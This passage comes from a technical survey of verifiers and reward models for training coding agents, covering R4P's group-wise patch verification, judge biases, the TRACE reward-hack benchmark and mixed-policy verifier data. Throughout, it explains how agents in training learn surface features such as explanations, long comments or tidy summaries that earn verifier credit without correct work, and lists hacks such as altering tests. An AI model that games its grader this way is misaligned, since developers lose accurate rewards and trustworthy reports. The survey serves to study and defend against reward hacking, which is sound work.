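Most of these cases are consistent with a common cause. A feature accompanies correct work in the verifier's training examples, so the verifier gives it credit, and the agent learns to produce the feature without the correct work. Suppose a verifier learns from 1,000 patches, half of them correct, and a detailed explanation accompanies 400 of the correct patches and 200 of the wrong ones. Then 67% of the patches with an explanation are correct (400 of 600), compared with 25% of those without one (100 of 400). A verifier that uses only this feature would score patches with an explanation at 0.67 and the rest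 at 0.25, and its scores would be perfectly calibrated on these examples.

Now suppose training teaches the agent to explain every patch but doesn't improve its code. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.67, while half the patches are still wrong. Because every patch now has an explanation, having one no longer helps the verifier tell correct patches from wrong ones. A different agent that always writes explanations would cause the same error without any training, which is one reason to train verifiers on several agents' work.

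None of these studies traced a feature back to the grader's training data, so the common cause is an inference. It explains the credit for long solutions and narration well, since careful work often takes more steps and honest reports contain real evidence. It explains the code strings in Gaia2 less well, because the judge had probably seen few correct answers of that kind. The agent seems instead to have found unfamiliar input that the judge couldn't handle. The omissions work differently, since the reviewers lacked the information they needed to notice the fault.

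Training also reinforces some features for longer than others. Once every attempt in a group has an explanation, having one no longer changes the attempts' relative scores, so GRPO stops rewarding it. But however long the pages in a group become, one can still be longer than the others, so a judge that favours length can keep pushing the agent towards more code.

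## Group-wise verification of candidate patches

A reviewer who reads one patch alone can easily miss what it leaves out. If another attempt at the same issue handles empty lists and this one doesn't, the reviewer can spot the omission by comparing them. R4P, the group-wise verifier that Xu and colleagues trained, relies on such comparisons.

### How R4P judges four patches

R4P receives the text of an issue and four numbered patches, but not the tests, the developers' fix, the agents' trajectories or the rest of the repository. It is prompted to review, criticise and compare the patches, and to end its reasoning with the numbers of those that resolve the issue. It can list all four patches or none.

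When R4P grades an agent in training, a patch on the list counts as correct and any other patch counts as wrong. R4P grades sets of more than four patches in groups of four and pads smaller sets with empty patches. A patch's reward can therefore depend on the other patches in its prompt. For example, a repair that passes alongside three obvious failures might fail alongside three tidier repairs. The other patches change as the agent changes, so the reward for a given patch can shift during training even though R4P stays the same.

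To collect training data, Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each of the 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks six times, using the agent software OpenHands. They labelled the resulting 14,628 patches by running tests, and about 30% passed. The six patches for each task can form 15 groups of four. The researchers selected 7,599 groups, with about equal numbers containing zero, one, two, three and four correct patches. Without this balancing, a verifier could have judged about 70% of the patches correctly by rejecting every patch. Any two groups from the same task share at least two of their four patches.

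They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct for 225 steps with GRPO, sampling 16 verdicts on each prompt. The reward for a verdict is

reward = number of patches judged correctly ÷ 4

or zero if the model gives no list in the required format. Suppose patches 1 and 3 are correct and the model lists 1 and 4. It is right to accept patch 1 and to leave out patch 2, but wrong about the other two, so it earns 0.5.

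*Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, GVPO, that trains the agent itself and, despite its name, doesn't ask a model to compare patches. It combines the final outcome with errors that occur while the agent's code runs, such as syntax errors and exceptions, and uses them to correct the advantages of individual steps. In AppWorld, an environment for interactive coding agents, a 32-billion-parameter agent trained with GVPO scored 3.7% higher than the strongest earlier agent of that size trained by reinforcement learning. Group Variance Policy Optimization, also abbreviated GVPO, changes the loss function in GRPO and isn't a verifier either (*GVPO*, 2025).

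### What the reward does about guessing

Xu and colleagues argue that the group format protects the verifier's training from reward hacking, because random guesses about four patches rarely earn the full reward. However, a guesser still earns 0.5 on average. The format only narrows the spread of rewards, since averaging four independent guesses cuts the variance to a quarter of its single-guess value of 0.25, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25.

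Basic GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales the differences back up, so the smaller spread doesn't by itself weaken the reinforcement of lucky guesses. But the reward separates guessing from sound reasoning more reliably. Suppose sound reasoning judges each patch correctly 90% of the time, guessing is correct 50% of the time, and errors on different patches are independent.

| Outcome | One patch per prompt | Four patches per prompt |
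|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning earns more than the guess | 45% | 83% |
| They earn the same | 50% | 13% |
| The guess earns more | 5% | 4% |

With one patch per prompt, half of these comparisons end in a tie and can't train the verifier to prefer sound reasoning. Using four patches makes ties rare, but the advantage is smaller if errors within a prompt are correlated, for example because the model has misunderstood the issue.

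This protection doesn't extend to an agent that later trains against R4P, because the agent changes its patches instead of guessing labels. If wrong patches with long comments often pass the tests that label the training data, R4P can learn to favor patches with long comments, even if it never guesses a label correctly by luck.

The training results support the group format, though less strongly than the paper suggests. Xu and colleagues report that group-wise training converged smoothly, while point-wise training was unstable and barely beat ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning. But for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two gains were similar. Point-wise training raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, from 54.0% to 63.4%, and group-wise training raised it by 11.0, from 60.0% to 71.0%. Of the final 7.6-point difference between the formats, 6.0 points existed before any training.

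### Accuracy on patches from four agents

The main test uses 1,340 patches, four for each of 335 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches come from the published submissions of four agents, and 669 are correct according to the benchmark's tests. The table gives the results of the group-wise test and, for comparison, how often each model would get a whole group right if its errors were independent.

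| Verifier | Patches judged correctly | Whole groups judged correctly | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4P | 72.2% | 41.8% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 34.6% | 27.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 71.5% | 36.4% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before training | 61.9% | 18.5% | 14.7% |

Training added about ten points to the base model's accuracy. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, emphasised that R4P surpassed o3, but the difference of 0.7 points, or about nine patches, is too small to rank them. The revised version makes more cautious claims and adds GPT-5, which reached 76.2%. R4P's main appeal is its low cost, since it is probably much smaller than the commercial models.

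R4P's lead is clearer when whole groups are compared. It tends to judge either all of an issue's patches correctly or more than one incorrectly. In the 58% of groups with at least one error, it misjudged 1.9 patches on average.

GRPO needs a verifier that can distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same task. A smaller test measures this more directly by pairing one correct and one incorrect patch for each issue. R4P chose the correct patch in 69.8% of pairs, compared with 66.8% to 69.7% for three general reward models that weren't built to verify patches. R4P had almost no advantage on this test, though it wasn't trained to choose between two patches.

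Faults in the benchmark's tests also affect the accuracy figures. Some of the 669 patches labelled correct are probably wrong, and a verifier would score lower for identifying them as wrong. Accuracy varied between repositories, from 56.2% on Astropy to 100% on Seaborn, with 85.0% on Requests.

Xu and colleagues present R4P's consistency as a strength. When they sampled 32 verdicts per patch, 88.8% of the patches received the same verdict every time. But R4P's verdicts are wrong for about 28% of patches. If the consistency figure holds for the test set, only about 11% of patches received mixed verdicts, so at least a sixth of all patches received the same wrong verdict in every sample. An agent can learn to exploit such repeatable errors, while random errors mainly slow its training.

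### One patch alone or four together

Xu and colleagues also gave general models the same patches one at a time. Both models in the table below accepted far fewer wrong patches when they saw four together, but they also rejected far more of the correct ones.

| Model | Patches per prompt | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 57.2% | 8.5% | 67.1% |
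| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 24.2% | 28.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 76.1% | 2.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 34.4% | 27.2% | 68.1% |

The paper also gives rates for the small Qwen model, but the group-wise rates imply an accuracy of about 68%, which matches neither the model's 60.0% before training nor its 71.0% afterwards.

This trade-off looks favourable for training an agent. Egashira and colleagues found in their experiments that systematic false positives did more lasting damage than false negatives. If the errors here were random, switching from single-patch to group-wise verdicts would also bring the expected update closer to the ideal one. It would rise from 0.34 to 0.47 times the ideal update with Gemini as the verifier, and from 0.22 to 0.38 times with Claude.

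Xu and colleagues conclude that models overestimate a patch when they judge it alone and that comparison helps them find subtle bugs. Part of the change may instead come from a stricter standard. Asking which of four patches resolve an issue implies that some don't, and in this test half of them didn't. A lenient judge can do better on such a set just by rejecting more patches, and a point-wise verifier that gives graded scores could do the same with a higher pass mark. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the formats at the same false-positive rate, and on sets where nearly all or nearly none of the patches are correct.

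### What comparison exposes and what it misses

An appendix to the revised paper describes a case from Django, which passes requests through layers called middleware. Some layers run synchronously and others asynchronously. While loading a layer, Django adapted the request handler to that layer's style before determining whether the layer would be used. If the layer was then skipped, the next layer could receive a handler in the wrong style.

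Patches 2 and 3 keep the adapted handler in a temporary variable, pass it to the new layer, and replace the original handler only if the layer stays. Patches 1 and 4 create the layer first and adapt the handler afterwards. This order also avoids the leftover change, so patch 4 looks sensible when read alone. Comparing it with patch 2 shows that its new layer receives a handler not yet adapted to the layer's style.

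Claude Sonnet 4 first judged that patch 4 could work. Comparing the candidates led it to reject the patch, which is the intended benefit of group-wise verification. But it then compared patches 2 and 3, which behave identically, and kept only patch 3. It objected to an extra level of nesting in patch 2 and found patch 3 cleaner, with a clearer comment. Xu and colleagues suggest that, after long reasoning, the model forgot to find every correct patch and began to look for the best one.

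If an agent had written these patches in training, the mistake would have changed their rewards from 0, 1, 1 and 0 to 0, 0, 1 and 0. Patch 2's advantage under GRPO would have fallen from +1 to −0.58, and patch 3's would have risen from +1 to +1.73. The agent would have learned to prefer flatter code and comments, although neither made the repair more correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead accepted patch 2 and rejected patch 3 because it misunderstood how Python handles exceptions. R4P itself accepted a wrong patch in this group.

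Comparing candidate patches can't reveal an error they all share. In Guo and colleagues' study, a Django filter patch had a check for true or false that also let through the number 1. If an agent made four attempts with that same check but different placements and error messages, comparing them would draw attention to those differences. All four patches would accept the number 1, so no difference between them would point to the fault, and their agreement might even look like evidence that the check is right.

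If the verifier accepts all four patches in a group, their rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update. If three patches are faulty and one correctly rejects the number 1, comparing them may help or hurt. The extra check may reveal what the other three lack, or the verifier may treat it as unnecessary because the other three omit it. If the verifier therefore rejects only the correct patch, that patch gets an advantage of −1.73 and each faulty patch gets +0.58.

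Such groups should be more common in training, where one policy writes all the attempts, than in R4P's test, where the patches came from four agents. On hard tasks, a group may also have no correct patch for comparison. If a policy solves a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, 66% of groups of four contain only wrong patches. At a 50% success rate, 6% do. Groups are therefore least likely to include a correct patch on the tasks where an isolated false positive gets the largest advantage.

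R4P's accuracy approached 90% when the patches in a group were very similar or very different, and was lower in between. Xu and colleagues reason that small differences stand out among similar patches, while different patches provide more context about the code. Very similar patches also tend to be all correct or all wrong, so one correct judgement can be enough to label all four. That would raise average accuracy without helping the verifier find a fault that all the patches share.

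R4P's accuracy also rose with patch length, from 70.9% on patches that changed up to 25 lines to 81.8% at 51 to 70 lines and 96.6% above 100 lines. Xu and colleagues attribute this to longer patches giving the verifier more to compare. But agents that misunderstand a bug may also write long patches. If nearly all the longest patches in the test set were wrong, a verifier could do equally well on them by rejecting any long patch.

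The R4P paper recommends withholding rewards from extremely short patches because R4P judges them less reliably. Following this advice during training would be risky, since a correct repair for the `kernS` bug may need only a line or two, and an agent that gets no reward for short repairs has a reason to pad them.

### Does comparison favour surface features?

Studies of other judging tasks disagree about whether comparing responses improves a judge's decisions, and much of the disagreement depends on what the judge compares. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to patch verification. It uses 5,352 pairs of responses, each with one correct and one incorrect, drawn from competition programming problems and covering code writing, code repair and test writing. Judges did better when choosing between two responses than when scoring each one separately.

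The mistakes in those pairs arose naturally when capable models tried to solve the problems. The format also guarantees that exactly one response is correct, a guarantee the judge wouldn't have in training. If the judge finds a bug in the first response, it can choose the second without checking it. R4P has no such guarantee, since any number of its four patches may be correct.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested judges on ordinary answers to general questions and on adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. Their remedy, PrePair, has the model analyse each answer alone and then compare the answers using both analyses. The table gives each judge's agreement with human labels.

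| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared | Adversarial pairs, scored separately | Adversarial pairs, compared | Adversarial pairs, PrePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |

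With comparison, every judge did better on ordinary pairs but worse on adversarial ones. The adversarial loss was 16 percentage points for the weakest judge but only 2 for GPT-4o, so current models may lose even less.

The judges often recognised the fault and chose the faulty answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong choice and found that 64 had correctly described the weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 did something similar with the Django patches when it called patch 2 sound and then left it out. Asking for separate analyses within a single comparison prompt helped GPT-4o mini much less than PrePair did (68.7% against 78.1%), so hiding the rival answer during the analysis seems to matter. A version of PrePair for patches would need four separate analyses before each group verdict, which would make it slower than R4P.

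An agent in training resembles the source of the adversarial pairs more than the source of the ordinary ones. Training reinforces whatever patches the verifier scores highly, including faulty ones, even though the agent doesn't set out to deceive. R4P's accuracy on ordinary patches from four agents is therefore weak evidence of how well comparing patches would work late in training.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of style by rewriting the answer a judge had rejected to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences when judges compared two answers directly, and 9% when they scored each answer alone. The four judges were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Because the questions were open-ended, some rewrites may have improved the answer, but that should have affected both formats.

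In another of their tests, judges had to assess only whether two answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them. Judges that scored the answers separately gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, while judges that compared them called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. Under GRPO, a tie between equally good attempts produces no update, but a forced preference trains the agent towards whatever feature decided the preference. R4P's format makes ties easy because it can accept or reject any number of patches, but the Django case shows that a model may still look for a single winner.

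Tied scores can also hide real differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that scoring responses separately gave two responses the same score 67% of the time. On 3,662 tied pairs in which one response was better, direct comparison nearly always produced a decision and was right 78.5% of the time.

A coarse scale can hide biases in the same way. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge speech, found that one judge gave louder and normal recordings the same scores but preferred the louder one in 59.1% of direct comparisons. The comparison may have revealed a bias that the judge already had. Whether comparison creates a bias or reveals it makes little difference for training, because a preference that never changes a score can affect the agent only when comparison turns it into reward.

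Separate scoring also has weaknesses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that earlier studies found judges more biased by length and tone when comparing responses, but more easily fooled by adversarial responses when scoring them separately. This seems to contradict Jeong and colleagues, whose judges did better on adversarial pairs when they scored each response separately. However, "adversarial" covers different attacks, and a judge that resists a polished wrong answer may still be fooled by another kind of attack.

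### The order of the candidates

A comparative judge may also favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two pieces of code could substantially change a judge's accuracy. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested how well judges predict developers' preferences, and measured the gap between the judges' overall accuracy and their accuracy when order is taken into account. The gap was 8–24% for general commercial models and 10–45% for models fine-tuned as judges. Reward models that score each response separately had no gap.

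R4P's 32 repeated verdicts measure how much its answers vary between samples, not how much they vary with the order of the patches. Four patches can appear in 24 orders. Rotating them so that each appears once in every position would take four verdicts per group instead of one.

Order effects are probably less dangerous in training than a preference for long comments or flat code, because an agent can't choose where its patch appears. If the software shuffles the patches, a bias towards the first position benefits good and bad patches equally often, so it adds random error that slows learning but doesn't reward any particular habit. In best-of-k selection, the same bias can cause the wrong patch to win.

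Judging one answer at a time doesn't remove order effects if the judge uses a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that scored stories or article summaries on several criteria in a single prompt. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position in the list.

### Finding reward hacks by contrast

Comparison can also help a model detect cheating in the record of an attempt. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 trajectories, 249 of which contain no hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories as realistic conversations between a user and a coding agent, and three software engineers reviewed them. The hacks fall into 54 types, from altering tests to flooding the code with comments.

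Detectors received trajectories either singly or in clusters of five or ten. The main measure was macro F1, which accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms and averages the scores for hacked and clean trajectories. GPT-5.2 scored 45% on single trajectories and 63% on clusters.

A coin flip would score about 50% on the full set, so 45% is a very poor result. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged trajectories one at a time, it never wrongly flagged one as a hack, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it judged them in clusters of ten. Some of this improvement may have come from flagging trajectories more readily, much as general models applied a stricter standard to groups of patches.

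Grouping trajectories also appears to help detectors identify the type of hack they have found. Deshpande and colleagues tested this, and every model scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on single trajectories. Scores rose by about 35% in clusters of five, with little further gain in clusters of ten. Models were good at naming mechanical hacks such as changed tests, but much worse at recognising leaked information, misuse of tools or manipulation of style.

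The detectors also often treated a hacked solution as legitimate if the user in the conversation accepted it or the agent openly described what was wrong with its work.

TRACE's trajectories depict many different invented projects, whereas a GRPO sampling group contains attempts at a single task. A TRACE cluster therefore gives the detector examples of ordinary work but not other solutions to the same task. Comparing attempts at one task might work better because differences would be easier to interpret, but it might work worse if all the attempts contain the same hack.

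Every detector identified hacks more accurately when 90% of a cluster was clean than when only 25% was. In a training run, comparing attempts should therefore work best while a hack is still rare. Once most attempts contain the hack, it looks normal. Developers could preserve the contrast by adding attempts from earlier in training or from other agents.

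## Mixed-policy data for training the verifier

Attempts from other agents can also help earlier, when developers train the verifier. Training data is on-policy if it comes from the agent that the verifier will score, and off-policy if it comes from a different agent. Mixed-policy data combines the two.

### How a verifier's training data goes out of date

Once training makes a surface feature common, a verifier that relies on it gives scores that are too high. An invented example with two agents shows how mixed data can reduce this error. Suppose 40% of agent A's attempts end with a tidy summary. Of these, 80% are correct, compared with 30% of the rest, so half of A's attempts are correct overall. A verifier that has learned only this pattern scores attempts with a summary at 0.80 and the others at 0.30. Its average score is 0.50, and it is perfectly calibrated on A's attempts.

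If training on these scores leads A to write a summary in 95% of its attempts, but still only half of the attempts are correct, the average score rises to 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.775.

Suppose the developers had added an equal number of attempts by agent B to the verifier's training data. Agent B writes a summary in 90% of its attempts. Half of the attempts with a summary are correct, and so are half of those without one. The table assumes 100 attempts from each agent.

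| Training data | Correct with a summary | Correct without one | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 32 of 40 (0.80) | 18 of 60 (0.30) | 0.50 |
| B alone | 45 of 90 (0.50) | 5 of 10 (0.50) | 0 |
| A and B | 77 of 130 (0.59) | 23 of 70 (0.33) | 0.26 |

After A's training, the mixed verifier would give A's attempts an average score of 0.58, much closer to the true 0.50. However, it is less accurate before A changes, when it gives A's attempts an average of 0.43 while the verifier trained on A alone is exactly right.

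A smaller score gap between attempts with and without a summary protects the agent only if the verifier also uses better evidence. If the verifier uses only the summary, every score is one of two values, and the size of the gap has no effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But suppose the verifier also reads the code and, on that basis, scores correct attempts 0.40 higher than wrong ones. If having a summary adds 0.50, a wrong attempt with a summary scores 0.10 higher than a correct attempt without one. If it adds only 0.26, the correct attempt scores 0.14 higher.

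Mixing helps only if the relationship between the feature and correctness differs between agents. If B's attempts, like A's, were correct 80% of the time with a summary and 30% of the time without one, the combined data would show the same two rates, however many summaries B wrote.

Mixing attempts from different agents can create a misleading correlation between style and correctness. Suppose a strong agent is correct 70% of the time and writes summaries in 90% of its attempts, while a weak one is correct 30% of the time and writes them in 10%. Within each agent's attempts, summaries are unrelated to correctness. But in an equal mix of the two, 66% of attempts with a summary are correct, compared with 34% of those without one, so the verifier learns to reward the strong agent's style. Developers can prevent this by taking equal numbers of correct and incorrect attempts from each agent.

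### SWE-Gym's early experiment

In 2024, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to label each trajectory as a success or a failure. They used 443 successful trajectories from Claude and GPT-4o and 875 from their own fine-tuned Qwen agent. They matched each set with an equal number of failures, for a total of 2,636 trajectories.

When this verifier chose among eight attempts by the Qwen agent, the chosen attempt was correct on about 27% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. A verifier trained only on Claude's and GPT-4o's attempts levelled off at around 22%, barely above the agent's 20.6% with a single attempt. Training only on the Qwen agent's attempts improved results moderately.

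The difference between 27% and 22% is about 25 tasks, but the mixture may not account for all of it. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the Claude and GPT-4o data could supply at most 886 examples, a third the size of the mixed set. The fine-tuning method also mattered. On the mixed data, a verifier trained by adjusting a small set of added parameters reached 29.8%, while one trained by adjusting all the model's parameters reached 27.2%.

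### SWE-RM's comparison of agents

Shum and colleagues trained their verifier, SWE-RM, on far more data. They collected over 400,000 trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, and Claude Sonnet 4, working in the agent programs OpenHands and SWE-Agent. Many attempts failed, stopped early or contained faulty tool calls, which left about 100,000 usable trajectories from some 170 repositories. SWE-RM has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. It reads the whole trajectory and the patch, and computes its score the same way as Jain and colleagues' verifier.

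To test the effect of mixing on-policy and off-policy data, Shum and colleagues trained separate verifiers on tasks from SWE-rebench, an automatically built collection. The on-policy data came from whichever Qwen3-Coder model the verifier would score, and the off-policy data came from Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the verifiers on 32 attempts at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. RM@32 is the percentage of tasks solved when the verifier chooses one of the 32 attempts.

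| Agent scored | Training data | AUC | Calibration error | RM@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | On-policy | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6 |
| Flash | Off-policy | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2 |
| Flash | Mixed | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6 |
| Max | On-policy | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0 |
| Max | Off-policy | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6 |
| Max | Mixed | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2 |

Mixed data gave the best AUC for both agents, Flash and Max. It also gave the best calibration for Flash, but on-policy data gave better calibration for Max. Mixed data produced the highest RM@32 for Flash but the lowest for Max. Shum and colleagues conclude that mixing offers a better overall balance and helps the verifier generalise.

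The RM@32 differences are too small to support any ranking. Max's drop from 71.0% to 70.2% is four tasks out of 500. If the two verifiers' choices had different outcomes on only those four tasks, all four would favor the same verifier one time in eight even if the verifiers were equally good. A net difference of four is more likely to arise by chance if the outcomes differed on more tasks. For Flash, mixed data led on-policy data by five tasks and off-policy data by seven. The seven-task lead could also be chance if the two verifiers' outcomes differed on about thirty tasks.

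Mixed data raised AUC by 0.019 to 0.026. By a standard approximation, a single AUC would have a standard error of about 0.004 if the 16,000 attempts were independent. But the attempts come from only 500 tasks, and counting each task as one observation would give a standard error of about 0.02. The true uncertainty lies between these values, though it is smaller when comparing two verifiers on the same attempts. The improvement appears for both agents, which is encouraging, but both tests use the same 500 tasks.

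Differences between training runs add uncertainty that a larger test set wouldn't remove. The finished SWE-RM was trained on more data, but its AUC on Flash was 0.783, lower than the mixed verifier's 0.804 in this comparison. Other details of training can therefore change AUC by as much as the mixture did. Shum and colleagues report one result for each setting and don't say how many trajectories each of these verifiers was trained on, so some of the mixture's benefit may come from a larger training set.

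Flash's improvement in calibration, from 0.148 to 0.033, is the result that chance explains least easily. Max's calibration got worse by only 0.015.

None of these figures measures protection against drift, because the verifiers scored attempts by agents that had not trained against them. In the invented example, a verifier trained on the agent's own work should do best before the agent trains against it. The better AUC with mixed data may therefore reflect the variety of the examples rather than resistance to a changing agent. Testing resistance would require training an agent on each verifier's scores, then measuring that verifier again on the agent's later attempts.

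### Amount, ratio, source and context

Shum and colleagues varied other properties of the training data. The table gives the range of results for each choice, and a dash means they reported no comparable figures.

| What they varied | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | RM@32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (3 settings) | 0.778–0.804 | 0.727–0.751 | 0.033–0.148 | 0.067–0.145 | 70.2–71.0 |
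| Source of tasks (7) | 0.776–0.814 | 0.736–0.774 | 0.033–0.138 | 0.033–0.107 | 70.0–72.0 |
| Ratio of correct to incorrect (5) | 0.778–0.805 | 0.734–0.755 | 0.080–0.349 | 0.121–0.541 | 69.4–71.8 |
| Context length (5) | – | – | – | – | 66.8–74.4 |

The ranges allow only a rough comparison, because testing more settings for a choice tends to widen its range. Still, the choice of agents doesn't clearly matter more than the choice of tasks. Training on SWE-rebench alone gave an AUC of 0.814 for Flash and 0.774 for Max, compared with 0.776 and 0.742 for SWE-Gym alone. Adding SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, a collection of synthetic tasks, to SWE-rebench lowered AUC slightly, to 0.807 and 0.766, but reduced the calibration error for Max from 0.048 to 0.033.

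The ratio of correct to incorrect examples had the largest effect on calibration. Shum and colleagues tried ratios from 2:1 to 1:8 and chose 2:1, which had the best AUC and calibration for both agents. Much of the effect probably comes from the verifier learning the success rate in its training data. At 1:8, only 11% of the training examples are correct, but Max solves 67% of the test tasks in a single attempt. This gap of 56 percentage points is close to the calibration error on Max's attempts, which was 0.541. AUC changed little, since lowering all the scores leaves their order the same. Developers can largely correct such a shift by using a small labelled sample to adjust the scores.

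More training data also reduced calibration error, from 0.481 with 500 examples to 0.067 with 100,000, though the error rose from 0.158 to 0.232 between 2,000 and 5,000 examples. This irregularity is another reason not to read much into differences of a few hundredths. Selection improved little beyond 25,000 examples. With fewer than 5,000, it could get worse as the number of attempts grew, because more attempts meant more chances for a wrong one to receive a very high score. Selecting from many attempts is a mild form of optimising against the verifier, and a poorly trained verifier can fail even under this.

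Context length had the largest effect on selection. A verifier limited to 16,000 tokens could score only 0.5% of Max's attempts, and the success rate was 66.8%, about the same as making one attempt. With 128,000 tokens, the verifier could score 99.5% of the attempts, and the success rate rose to 73.0%. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and the rate rose to 74.4%, though the few extra attempts may not explain all of the last gain.

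The mixture of agents can't be credited with the opposite training effects of the two verifiers that were equally good at selection, because they also differed in task sources and ratio. Both had 20,000 training examples and the same context length, but the successful one used mixed agents, several task sources and a 2:1 ratio, while the other used only Claude's attempts, only SWE-rebench and a 1:4 ratio. Their calibration errors on Max's attempts were 0.077 and 0.210, a gap of 0.133. In the separate test of ratios, moving from 2:1 to 1:4 raised the calibration error on Max by 0.178. The pair's AUCs differed by 0.095, more than the difference produced by any single choice in the table.

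### Verifiers facing unseen agents

A better test of generalisation uses an agent that supplied none of the training data. Shum and colleagues tested SWE-RM on attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, which isn't among the three models they list as sources of that data. The DeepSWE verifier in the table is an improved version of the one Jain and colleagues trained.

| Verifier | AUC | Calibration error | RM@32 |
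|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | 0.748 | 0.080 | 48.8 |
| DeepSWE | 0.732 | 0.118 | 44.6 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.718 | 0.164 | 41.6 |

OpenHands-LM-32B solves 37.2% of the tasks with one attempt, so using SWE-RM to choose among attempts added 11.6 percentage points. This is slightly more than the 10.4 points it added for Flash, although its AUC and calibration were somewhat better on the familiar agents. SWE-RM therefore works on at least one new agent. Its lead over the older verifiers can't be credited to mixed data alone, because it also had a longer context and many more training examples, and SWE-Gym's verifier was trained on mixed data too.

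SWE-Gym's verifier also shows how misleading AUC can be with new agents. On Flash's attempts, its AUC was 0.776, almost equal to SWE-RM's 0.783. But the attempts it chose solved only 51.2% of the tasks, slightly less than the 51.6% Flash solved with a single attempt, while the attempts SWE-RM chose solved 62.0%. One possible reason is that SWE-Gym's verifier recognises easy tasks but can't distinguish between attempts at the same task. Another is its limit of 32,000 tokens, which many of Flash's attempts may exceed.

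The same verifiers did worse on a newer benchmark. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) assembled 776 trajectories, half of them correct, with 500 from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. SWE-Gym's verifier had an AUC of 0.610 on the SWE-bench Verified trajectories and 0.537 on the Multi-SWE-bench Flash ones, where random scoring would give 0.5. DeepSWE's verifier fell from 0.667 to 0.629.

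The lower figures are consistent with verifiers getting worse as agents change, but they don't prove it, because the benchmark also differs from Shum and colleagues' test in how it selects attempts and, for the second set, in its programming languages. A controlled test would keep the tasks and the success rate fixed and vary only the agent.

The new verifier, also called Dockerless, had AUCs of 0.810 and 0.721 on the two sets. It writes a few questions about the patch, sends separate agents to search the repository for answers, and then judges the patch. Unlike the verifier in SWE-RM, it also reads the developers' own fix. Without any questions or searching, its AUC on the first set was still 0.783, so exploring the repository accounts for only a small part of its lead. Comparing a patch with a known fix may generalise better across agents than recognising a familiar style of work. The comparison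 could also penalise correct patches that take another approach, although in one published example Dockerless gave a very different but correct patch a score of 0.996.

A verifier can fail on tasks from some sources even when the agent stays the same. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a verifier on attempts by one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and tested it on the same model's attempts at other issues. It judged 78% of about 43,000 attempts correctly, compared with 66% if it had accepted every attempt. On tasks from R2E-Gym, its accuracy was 62%, below the 68% it would have achieved by accepting everything. Hu and Chong suggest this may be because R2E-Gym was the smallest of the three task sources. They leave training on other agents' attempts, and on other ratios of correct to incorrect examples, to future work.

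A more radical change is to train the verifier on data from everyday use. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes a verifier trained on records of developers working with agents, labeled by whether the developers merged the resulting code and whether it survived afterwards. Only 6% of the records have a label for merging and 4% for survival, so the verifier also learns to predict 24 descriptive features that are available for every record. Zeng and colleagues cite this work for the OpenHands Critic, one of the verifiers they tested, which had AUCs of 0.486 and 0.522, about the same as chance. If this is the same verifier, training on real use did not make it accurate on benchmark attempts.

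### Test errors that become labels

Adding more agents doesn't help with errors in the labels. SWE-Critix, Dockerless, SWE-RM and SWE-Gym's verifier all learned from test results, so they inherited the tests' mistakes. Shum and colleagues labelled SWE-RM's examples with fail-to-pass tests, so a patch that fixed the reported bug but broke something else could count as correct.

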